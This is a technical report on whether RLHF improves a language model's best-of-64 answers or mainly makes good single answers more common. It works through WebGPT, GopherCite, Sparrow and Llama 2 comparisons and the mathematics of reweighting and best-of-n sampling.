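# Does RLHF raise the best a language model can do, or only how often it does it?

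## What would it mean for RLHF to raise a model's ceiling?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which predicted internet text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT models, and later into the first ChatGPT. People clearly prefer the answers of models trained this way. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

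How the training produced that preference is less clear. It may have enabled the model to write answers it couldn't write before, or it may have made good answers that the model already gave occasionally more common. OpenAI leaned towards the second view, writing that the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. Its reason was that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data that went into pretraining. That argument depends on the training being small, and laboratories now spend far more computing power on reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes training after pretraining as drawing out potential the model already holds, but because of this increase expects the description to fit only the lighter recipes.

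A more direct test is to ask the model the same question 64 times before training and 64 times after, then check whether the best answer after training is better than the best answer before it.

### From text prediction to preference training

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) formally defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, including a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Software generates an answer by drawing one token after another at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt usually yields different answers each time. Some answers are common and some are very rare, and training changes how common each one is.

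Developers build that spread in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on an enormous body of text. The result is the base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives the example of prompting two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models name George W. Bush, but Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

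In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example answers to instructions, with the same next-token objective as before. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, by Lambert's count. The fine-tuned model answers in the right format and is usually the starting model, meaning the model just before reinforcement learning. The distinction between base model and starting model matters for the test with 64 answers, because a gain over the base model may have come from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

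Then come the preferences. People see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, take a case from a public dataset of such judgements. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril Ramaphosa with a warning that the information might be out of date; the person chose the Ramaphosa answer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, ties the number to the choices:

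$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing answers, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Because the formula uses only differences, adding a constant to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank answers, but its scores have no natural threshold for a good answer.

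In the last stage the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

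Here $\pi$ is the model under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. The two expectations $\mathbb{E}$ are averages over prompts and over the model's answers $y$ to each prompt. The first term inside the brackets is the average score. The objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the starting model to raise its score.

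The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is measured in nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the divergence for a procedure that keeps only the answers in some set and leaves their relative proportions unchanged. It is the negative logarithm of the fraction of the starting model's answers that fall in that set. The divergence is 3.0 nats if the set made up 5% of the starting model's answers, and 9.2 nats if it made up 0.01%.

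The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that optimising such a proxy too far can harm the quality it is meant to measure. In overoptimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. In its summarisation work, OpenAI could typically train to about 10 nats before quality began to decline.

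Some tasks don't need a model of human preferences because a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that must pass tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The same question about ceilings applies to RLVR, where success is much easier to count.

### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to one prompt and keeps the one ranked highest by a selector, which can be a reward model, a checking program or a person. The model itself doesn't change. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and used a reward model to choose among them, and found that adding reinforcement learning to this method gave no significant benefit. This finding is one source of the idea that RLHF leaves a model's ceiling unchanged.

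Here, a model's ceiling is the quality that best-of-n reaches with a stated n and selector, and its reliability is how often a single sample is good. If the selector ranks perfectly and no two answers tie, the best of 64 samples falls on average at about the 98.5th percentile of the answers the model would give to that prompt. Best-of-64 therefore finds an answer that is very good for that model with a modest number of samples, though the model can also produce better answers that take more samples to find.

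Where an answer is simply right or wrong, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. It equals best-of-k with a perfect checker as selector. If a single sample succeeds with probability $s$ and the samples are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

Human preferences have no perfect checker, so the experiment's result depends partly on the selector. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to some prompt are good. A batch of 64 then contains about three good answers on average, and a poor reward model used as the selector may well miss all three. If training raises the share to half, the batch contains about 32, and even a poor reward model will probably pick a good one. Best-of-64 then improves markedly, although the batch nearly always contained a good answer before training. The ceiling also depends on the sampling temperature, which changes the spread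 of answers. Nakano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, chosen by human evaluation, which makes likely tokens even likelier than they are under the model's raw probabilities.

### How much the claim says

People who say that RLHF does not raise a model's ceiling may mean different things. The boldest claim is that RLHF does not change best-of-64 performance at all. A more cautious claim is that RLHF may improve it, but much less than it improves best-of-1 performance. A third is that the trained model cannot give any answer that the starting model could not have given.

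No experiment can establish that training leaves best-of-64 exactly unchanged. With 400 human comparisons between two sets of winners, the standard error on the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so a model whose best answers have a true win rate of 53% could easily appear unchanged. The cautious reading is easier to support, but some of its support comes from the limits of the measure. If nearly every batch of 64 already contains a good answer, best-of-64 has almost no room to rise, so any effect of training will show up in best-of-1.

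Whether an answer is possible at all has little bearing on how best-of-64 behaves. Training can turn a once-in-a-million answer into a routine one, which raises best-of-64 sharply without adding anything that was strictly impossible before. Training can also produce new successes that exactly offset lost ones, leaving the total unchanged. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports one RLVR comparison in which the model solved 12 of 50 language questions within the sampling budget both before and after training. Ten of those questions were the same, while two were newly solved and two were no longer solved.

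### Finite samples, unlimited samples and non-zero probability

A model's "ceiling" can mean its best-of-n result at some finite n, such as 64; the limit that result approaches as n grows to infinity; or the set of answers to which the model assigns nonzero probability. Much of the disagreement over whether training "creates" abilities comes from switching between these meanings.

Non-zero probability rules out almost nothing as a standard for what a model can do. The last step in computing token probabilities is a function called the softmax, which turns any finite scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Every token therefore has some probability at every position, and so does every finite text. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) makes this point about recurrent networks, an older design, and Wu and colleagues make it about current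 models. By this standard, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, can already write a correct proof of any provable theorem if the proof fits within its output length, but nobody would call that an ability. The claim that RLHF adds no answer that previously had zero probability is true, but it would also be true if RLHF had made GPT-2 good at proving theorems.

Truncated sampling does give some answers a probability of exactly zero. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 95%, so an answer that needs any other token cannot appear. But the user chooses this cut-off. A small change in the model's probabilities can move a token across it, and changing the setting can bring the token back without any training. An answer that becomes possible in this way shouldn't count as a new ability, because only the sampler's cut-off had ruled it out.

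The limit of unlimited sampling is not a much better measure of the ceiling. With a perfect checker, pass@k approaches 100% on any prompt where the success probability is above zero, so any two untruncated models reach the same limit. Pass@k also rewards guessing, since a model that answers a yes-or-no question at random will almost always give the correct answer at least once in 64 samples. If a reward model selects the answer instead, best-of-n approaches the text with the highest reward score, which may be bad text under overoptimisation.

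The ceiling therefore has to be measured with a finite number of samples, n, which has to be stated each time because the answer depends on it. Wu and colleagues treat a question as accessible when the probability of a correct answer exceeds a chosen threshold. They calculate that after n failures in a row, one can be 95% confident that this probability is no higher than $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. The bound is about 0.037% for 8,192 samples and 4.6% for 64, so a model that fails a prompt 64 times in a row may still get it right about once in every 22 attempts.

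This reading of the ceiling separates sharpening from expansion. Sharpening makes good answers more likely when the starting model already gave them often enough to be useful. Expansion brings within reach good answers that the starting model would not have given in any practical number of samples. The boundary between the two depends on how many samples are drawn. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 is unlikely to appear in 64 samples but almost certain to appear in 100,000.

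### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose the starting model gives a good answer to a prompt 5% of the time, and a perfect selector picks the best answer from each batch. The chance that a batch of 64 contains at least one good answer is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96.2%. If training raises the single-sample rate to 50%, the best-of-1 success rate rises by 45 percentage points, but the best-of-64 rate rises by less than four, from 96.2% to nearly 100%.

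On a much harder prompt, the starting model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises the rate to one in 100. A user who asks once will hardly notice, since 99 answers in 100 still fail. But the chance of getting at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 0.6% to 47%.

| Prompt | Good answer in one sample | At least one good answer in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% → 50% | 96.2% → over 99.9% |
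| Hard | 0.01% → 1% | 0.6% → 47.4% |
| Twenty steps in a row | 0.0001% → 12.2% | 0.006% → over 99.9% |

Training made good answers more common in every row. Whether the ceiling appears to stay the same or rise sharply depends on the model's success rate on the prompt before training. For small improvements, best-of-64 rises by more than best-of-1 if that rate is below about 6.4%, and by less if it is above.

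Training raised the odds of a good answer more on the hard prompt (101-fold) than on the easy one (19-fold). But even with only a 19-fold increase, the hard prompt's best-of-64 success rate would climb from 0.6% to 11.4%, while a single sample would succeed less than 0.2% of the time. The smallest KL divergence that achieves the original change is also larger for the easy prompt, at about 0.83 nats compared with 0.04 for the hard one, because the hard prompt's output remains nearly all bad answers, in nearly the same proportions as before.

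The twenty-step row comes from an argument in a forum discussion of RLVR, *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*. If a task needs 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, which makes repeated sampling impractical. If training raised each step's success rate to 90%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the model would complete the task 12% of the time, and a batch of 64 attempts would almost always contain a success. This counts as expansion at the level of the whole task, even though training only sharpened steps the model could already do. Another participant replied that if training only makes single steps reliable, the gains on long tasks must still reach a limit, even if a very high one, which is compatible with the first argument.

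It is also unclear how training would achieve the improvement on hard prompts. Reinforcement learning learns from answers that the model itself samples, and if only one in 10,000 is good, a run may never sample a good one on that prompt. Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that best-of-n and later training succeed if and only if the pretrained model has enough coverage, meaning that it places enough probability on high-quality answers. On this account, both methods depend on good answers the pretrained model can already produce, and an improvement on a very hard prompt has to carry over from easier prompts where the model did sample good answers.

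Published results are averages over many prompts, so the mix of easy and hard prompts can affect whether training appears to raise a model's ceiling or mostly its reliability. In a test set with 90 prompts like the easy one and ten like the hard one, the training described above raises best-of-1 by 41 points and best-of-64 by eight, so the model appears mostly to have become more reliable. With 50 of each, best-of-1 rises by 23 points and best-of-64 by 25.

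## What did the comparisons of one sample with the best of 64 find?

To find out whether RLHF raises a model's ceiling, researchers need to compare single samples and best-of-n answers from both the starting model and the trained model. According to Lambert, researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for RLHF. If they only compare the starting model's best-of-n answer with one sample from the trained model, they learn which method gives better answers, but they don't measure the trained model's ceiling. Nakano and colleagues included all four in their work on WebGPT.

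### The WebGPT experiment

WebGPT answers open-ended questions, nearly all of them from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). One test question was why people decided certain words were "bad". The model works in a text-only browser. At each step it receives a summary containing the question, its past actions, the passages it has quoted so far and part of the current page. This summary is its only memory of earlier steps. It then issues a command, such as running a Bing search, clicking a link or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, or reaches a limit on actions or quoted text, it writes an answer that cites its quotations.

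GPT-3 could not do this after pretraining alone, because it had not learned the format of the commands. OpenAI therefore collected 6,209 demonstrations of people answering questions in the same browser. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes. OpenAI used them to fine-tune GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and then started the reinforcement learning from these supervised models.

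OpenAI also collected 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question. It told labellers to judge how well the cited sources supported each claim before giving an overall verdict, and a comparison took about ten minutes. About 16,000 of the comparisons were used to train the reward models and the rest for evaluation. Two labellers agreed 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other preferred an answer. At that level of disagreement, even a clearly better model would win well under 100% of comparisons.

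OpenAI did the reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm designed to keep each update to the model small. The reward model scored the finished answer, and the KL penalty applied at every token. The 175B model trained for 18 iterations and ended with a KL divergence of about 12 nats from its starting point, measured over a whole session of browsing and answering. OpenAI chose when to stop training mainly by the reward model's scores. For the 175B model, it also used human evaluations to compare a couple of limits on the KL divergence.

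For best-of-n, the supervised model ran the whole task n times, browsing included, and the same reward model picked the winner.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the 175B supervised model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. They preferred the 175B RL model's single answers to the supervised model's single answers 58% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so choosing among 64 answers helped more than twice as much as reinforcement learning. If the formula holds across both comparisons, labellers would prefer the supervised model's best-of-64 answer to a single RL answer about 61% of the time.

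These two results don't show whether RL raised the best the model can do, because the RL model didn't get 64 attempts in either. Nakano and colleagues tested that in further comparisons, measuring how often labellers preferred each RL model to the supervised model of the same size. In half of the comparisons each model gave one answer, and in the other half each gave its best of n answers. Labellers slightly preferred the RL models with one answer each, but not with best-of-n.

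Only the 175B pair used 64 answers, so WebGPT's human evidence on whether RLHF changes best-of-64 comes from one pair of models. The 13B pair used 16 answers and the 760M pair used four. OpenAI chose these numbers to use computing power efficiently at those model sizes. Since model size and the number of answers change together, the chart cannot show how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes as one model gets more attempts.

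Even the RL model's advantage with one answer depended on how well OpenAI had tuned the supervised model. The researchers used human evaluations and reward model scores to adjust its sampling temperature and the number of training passes through the demonstrations. This alone closed much of the gap they had originally seen between the supervised and RL models. A lower temperature, for example, can make single answers more dependable without any further training. Researchers who skip this tuning may credit RLHF with an improvement that better settings would also have produced.

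OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning in the WebGPT systems it chose for its main evaluation. The strongest of these was the 175B supervised model with best-of-64. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

### What the WebGPT design leaves open

The comparisons use one RL model of each size, from the point where OpenAI stopped training. If best-of-64 quality had risen during the first ten iterations and fallen back during the next eight, the final comparison would look the same as if quality had never changed.

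The reward model used to train the RL model also chose the best of the 64 answers, so the experiment measures how good a model's best answers are only when that reward model selects them. If training had led the model to write excellent answers that the reward model undervalued, the labellers would never have seen them. OpenAI trained a second reward model on separate comparisons. It predicted human preferences for the supervised model's best-of-n answers well, but OpenAI endorsed it only for cases where no reinforcement learning against a reward model had taken place. People could choose the best answers instead, but at ten minutes a comparison, a knockout among 64 answers would take over ten hours for each question.

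The result also applies only to reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Before GPT-3 was trained on demonstrations, it could not issue valid commands in this browser, so its best possible performance there was effectively zero. Supervised fine-tuning raised that a great deal. Reinforcement learning then added no clear improvement at best-of-n, and Nakano and colleagues suggest possible causes including overoptimisation and less varied answers.

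### GopherCite: two sets of questions, two different results

A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar comparison in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). They trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, to answer a question and back the answer with a word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google. Supervised fine-tuning lasted only 60 steps, to keep the variety of the pretrained model's output. They then fitted a reward model to 33,242 rated pairs of answers and used it for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

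Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Each model therefore has its own success rate, whereas WebGPT's preference rates only compare one model with another.

The first test used 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Reinforcement learning raised the single-answer success rate from 50.4% to 60.9%, a gain of 12 questions. With best-of-64, however, the supervised model succeeded on 80.0% and the RL model on 74.8%, a difference of six questions.

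The second test used 121 ELI5 questions, which need longer explanations. With one answer per question, reinforcement learning (RL) again led to success on 12 more questions, raising the success rate from 36.4% to 46.3%. This time the RL model stayed ahead when the reward model had more answers to choose from, at every number tested. It reached 66.9% with best-of-16, while the supervised model reached 57.9% with best-of-64.

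Menick and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning beats reinforcement learning once a reward model picks the answer, as in WebGPT. This conclusion fits their Natural Questions result but not their ELI5 result. Both differences are also uncertain. Treating the samples as independent gives a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points for the 5.2-point gap on Natural Questions and about 6.2 for the 9-point gap on ELI5. A question-by-question analysis might be more precise, since both models answered the same questions. The researchers also chose best-of-16 for the RL model because it scored highest on the test itself, which probably inflates its score a little.

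Raters' preferences make the ELI5 advantage look smaller. Raters preferred the supervised model's best-of-64 answers to top-rated Reddit answers 41.7% of the time, and the RL model's 42.9% of the time. The RL model's share of plausible ELI5 answers also fell as the number of candidates grew, so the reward model may have picked worse answers when it had more to choose from.

One possible reason for the split is that the reinforcement learning stage used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions, which the researchers wanted to prioritise. They suspect that this hurt performance on Natural Questions, and that the answers also became less varied. If the mix of questions explains the split, RLHF may raise the best a model can do on the kind of task it emphasises while lowering it on another. An average over both tasks could then show little change.

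### Sparrow: a comparison with eight answers

DeepMind made a similar comparison, with fewer samples, using its next system, a dialogue agent called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, which is based on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. For each reply, Sparrow drafts eight candidates, four without searching the web and four that each use a search result. It then chooses among them using two reward models. One predicts which reply people would prefer, and the other estimates the chance that a reply breaks a rule, such as the one against giving medical advice.

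Raters judged 57% of the supervised model's evidence-backed replies plausible and supported, compared with 68% for the RL model. With eight drafts each, the rates were 76% and 78%. The RL model's advantage fell from 11 points to two, with a standard error of about 3.6 points on the smaller difference.

However, the first comparison was uneven because the RL model used two drafts, one with a search and one without, and a reward model chose between them. Some of the 11 points may come from that choice. The percentages also cover only replies that included evidence, so the models may have been judged on different turns of conversation.

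| Test | Supervised, one answer | RL, one answer | Supervised, best-of-n | RL, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite, Natural Questions | 50.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% (n = 64) | 74.8% (n = 64) |
| GopherCite, ELI5 | 36.4% | 46.3% | 57.9% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |
| Sparrow, replies with evidence | 57% | 68% (n = 2) | 76% (n = 8) | 78% (n = 8) |

On other measures, reinforcement learning still helped when Sparrow chose from eight drafts. The RL model with eight drafts did best of all the models tested, both in raters' preferences and in resisting people who tried to make it break its rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* therefore calls reinforcement learning and best-of-n complementary. The result shows that the answer can depend on which quality raters are asked about, though eight drafts are too few to show whether reinforcement learning would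 still help at 64.

### Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

Anthropic tested best-of-n on a 52-billion-parameter model that had not been through RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the model's ratings with 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples on the Elo scale used in chess. Anthropic's most developed RLHF models, retrained in several rounds as new human comparisons came in, performed about as well as best-of-64 or better. This is a stronger result for RLHF than WebGPT's, where the single-answer gain was well below the gain from best-of-64.

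The comparison could also be evidence about the ceiling, even though it gives the RLHF models only one answer each. If a single answer from a trained model is better on average than the starting model's best-of-64, the trained model's own best-of-64 should be better too, unless the selector does worse than picking at random. If the two are equal, RLHF may only have made single answers as good as the best ones the model already gave. Anthropic's comparison was too rough and indirect to distinguish these two cases.

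For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta drew up to 100 answers to each training prompt, scored them with a reward model, and plotted the highest and median scores against the number of answers. The highest score rose with more answers, while the median stayed flat. The curves don't track the progress of training, so they don't directly show whether RLHF raises the best a model can do. Meta used the gap between the two scores to estimate how much it could gain by fine-tuning the model on its own best answers. It trained the first versions of its RLHF model this way and added PPO later.

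Meta also plotted the highest score at different temperatures for a supervised model and an RLHF model. The best temperature for the RLHF model was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing between 10 and 100 answers, and it changed during training. A study that tunes the temperature for the starting model and uses it for both may therefore understate the best the trained model can do.

*Llama 2* comes closer to following a model through training when it compares successive versions, up to the fifth, RLHF-V5. Reward scores shifted upwards from version to version as the worst answers gradually disappeared. Greater reliability would produce this shift, but the shift doesn't show whether the best answers improved too. Training could also damage particular skills. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta says it fixed such problems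 by bringing back top-scoring samples from all earlier versions.

### Before and after, but not during

None of these studies measured the quality of both a single answer and the best of 64 at successive checkpoints of one RLHF run. The claim that the quality of the best of 64 doesn't change during preference training is therefore based on comparisons of models before and after training. Researchers could test it directly by saving the model at regular intervals, drawing 64 answers per prompt from each saved version, and picking the best with a selector that wasn't used in training. Human raters could then compare these answers with the best of 64 from the starting model.

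*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar analysis of a model trained with reinforcement learning to write code that draws pictures. The whole best-of-n curve was higher at every checkpoint than at an earlier one used as the baseline, although the gap narrowed as n grew. By fitting straight lines to the gaps, the researchers estimated that the baseline would need between one million and 100 million samples to catch up, but these figures are extrapolations. The baseline had also already had some reinforcement learning, so the analysis misses any change before that point. Still, the best of 64 on this task kept rising well into training, and comparing only the endpoints would not have shown when the improvement happened.

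## What should happen to the best of 64 if RLHF works as designed?

If a model's best answer out of 64 is no better after RLHF, that could be the normal result of preference training or a sign that a particular run fell short. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which can help distinguish the two. We can use it to work out how good an ideally trained model's best answer in 64 attempts would be, and compare that with the starting model's.

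### The model that RLHF aims for

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, solve a closely related objective by gathering both terms into one logarithm. The same steps here give

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

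where

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training cannot change $Z$, because it depends only on the starting model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when the trained model $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

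Ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If one answer scores a point more than another, training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000.

An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, but the multiplier has no upper limit. Take a prompt where one answer in a million is good and scores one point more than all the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability rises to 2.2%, and the chance of finding it in a batch of 64 rises from 0.006% to 75%. The KL divergence is only 0.19 nats. For practical purposes, this expands what the model can do, although the formula only reweights answers the model could already give. This increase would be hard to achieve in a real run, because the good answer might never be sampled.

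In the economics paper *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) proves that if the reward equals true quality, this reweighting never lowers the chance that an answer exceeds any given level of quality. The same must hold for the best of n answers, because the best falls short of a level only if all n do, and each is no more likely to fall short than before. Ideal RLHF therefore cannot lower the ceiling, as measured by its own reward, for any number of samples. How much it raises the ceiling depends on how the rewards of the starting model's answers are spread.

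### How far best-of-n moves a model

Best-of-n also reweights answers. We can rank all the starting model's answers to a prompt by reward and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two answers tie, a single sample is at or below position $u$ with probability $u$. The best of $n$ samples is at or below $u$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $u^n$.

Its win rate against a single sample follows from a simple count. Draw $n+1$ answers, give $n$ of them to best-of-n and keep the last as its opponent. Each answer is equally likely to be the best of the lot, so best-of-n wins with probability $n/(n+1)$. For 64 samples that is 98.5%. The KL divergence from the starting model is

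$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

or 3.17 nats for $n = 64$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula and the win rate of $n/(n+1)$ are only upper bounds. Researchers had long treated the formula as exact. The simplest counterexample in the paper is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most give the good output every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The win rate against a single sample also never exceeds 75%, counting a tie as half a win.

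The formula becomes inaccurate when the same answer repeats within a batch. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is one in a million, the error for 64 samples is at most 0.008 nats. The formula is usually accurate for long answers because each one is so improbable. But Beirami and colleagues found it clearly too high with only about 20 samples for "What is the capital of France?", which a model answers with the same few replies.

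Best-of-n beats the starting model almost as often as any model with the same KL divergence from it can. Gui and colleagues derived the model that wins most often at a given divergence. It reweights the starting model by $e^{cu}$, where the constant $c$ sets the divergence. Best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of this optimum at every $n$. The gap is widest at $n = 2$, where their formulas give 67.6% for the optimal model and 66.7% for best-of-2. At $n = 64$ the two win rates are practically identical, so no training method could stay within 3.17 nats of the starting model and beat it noticeably more than 98.5% of the time.

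Best-of-n exactly solves the RLHF objective for a particular reward. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reward is essentially $\log u$, where $u$ is the answer's percentile rank, and that $\beta$ equals $1/(n-1)$, which is 1/63 for best-of-64. The logarithm rewards avoiding bad answers more than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

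### Giving the trained model 64 attempts as well

It is therefore reasonable to imagine a training run that succeeds completely, so that one answer from the trained model is as good as the best of $m$ answers from the starting model. The trained model's own ceiling then follows from the distribution functions. One of its answers lands at or below position $u$ in the starting model's ranking with probability $u^m$. The best of $n$ such answers does so with probability

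$$(u^m)^n=u^{mn}$$

which is the distribution for the best of $mn$ answers from the starting model. Sessa and colleagues use the special case in which $m$ and $n$ are equal: applying best-of-n twice gives best-of-$n^2$. If training made single answers as good as the old best-of-64, the new best-of-64 would match the old best-of-4,096.

Now let both models have $n$ attempts. The starting model's best answer lands at or below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the trained model wins with probability

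$$\int_0^1 u^n\; mn\,u^{mn-1}\,du=\frac{mn}{mn+n}=\frac{m}{m+1}$$

A trained model of this kind should win just as often when both models have 64 attempts, or any other number, as when both have one.

In WebGPT, labellers preferred the RL model's single answers to the supervised model's 58% of the time, which gives $m = 0.58/0.42$, or about 1.4. This need not be a whole number, since Beirami and colleagues extend the distribution to any real $m$ of at least 1. The RL model's best-of-64 should then match the supervised model's best-of-88 and win 58% of comparisons with the supervised model's best-of-64. Instead, Nakano and colleagues found that the two models' best-of-64 answers nearly tied.

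That prediction is this report's own calculation. It assumes that the labellers and the reward model all rank the answers the same way, that there are no ties, and that training reaches the best-of-$m$ distribution exactly. The value of $m$ can differ between prompts, because if each prompt has its own constant win rate, the average over prompts is constant too.

### Bell curves and pass marks

A trained model can also be ideal without matching best-of-$m$. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives

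$$e^{-r^2/2}\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;e^{-(r-1/\beta)^2/2}$$

This is the same bell curve with its mean moved up to $1/\beta$. The spread does not change, so the best-of-n curve rises by $1/\beta$ at every $n$.

With $\beta = 0.5$, the average reward rises by two standard deviations, and the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model is 2 nats. The expected best-of-64 reward rises by the same amount, from 2.34 to 4.34. The starting model would need about 27 samples to match one answer from the trained model, but more than 80,000 to match the trained model's best of 64. The same gain in reward takes far more samples to match near the top because high rewards become rapidly rarer in the upper tail of a bell curve.

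A pass/fail reward gives the opposite result on easy prompts, where a batch of 64 nearly always contains a pass even before training. In the two-output example from Beirami and colleagues, training can raise the pass rate of a single answer from 50% to almost 100%, but best-of-64 can barely improve because its pass rate was already almost 100%.

The table compares four kinds of training, each scaled so that a single answer from the trained model beats one from the starting model 58% of the time, as in WebGPT. The figures are calculated on the assumption that the selector and the judge both detect every difference in quality.

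| Effect of training | Win rate, one answer each | Win rate, best of 64 each | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer matches the old best-of-1.38 | 58% | 58% | 0.05 nats |
| Bell curve moves up 0.29 standard deviations | 58% | 68% | 0.04 nats |
| Pass rate rises from 50% to 66% | 58% | 50% | 0.05 nats |
| Worst 16% of answers disappear | 58% | 54% | 0.17 nats |

The last row describes a model that stops giving its worst answers and keeps the rest in their old proportions. RLHF tends towards this when the reward is pass/fail, 84% of answers pass, and $\beta$ is very small. Beirami and colleagues study the equivalent sampling method, which redraws until an answer clears a threshold. The batch of 64 improves a little because all 64 answers now pass, as many as in a batch of 76 from the starting model.

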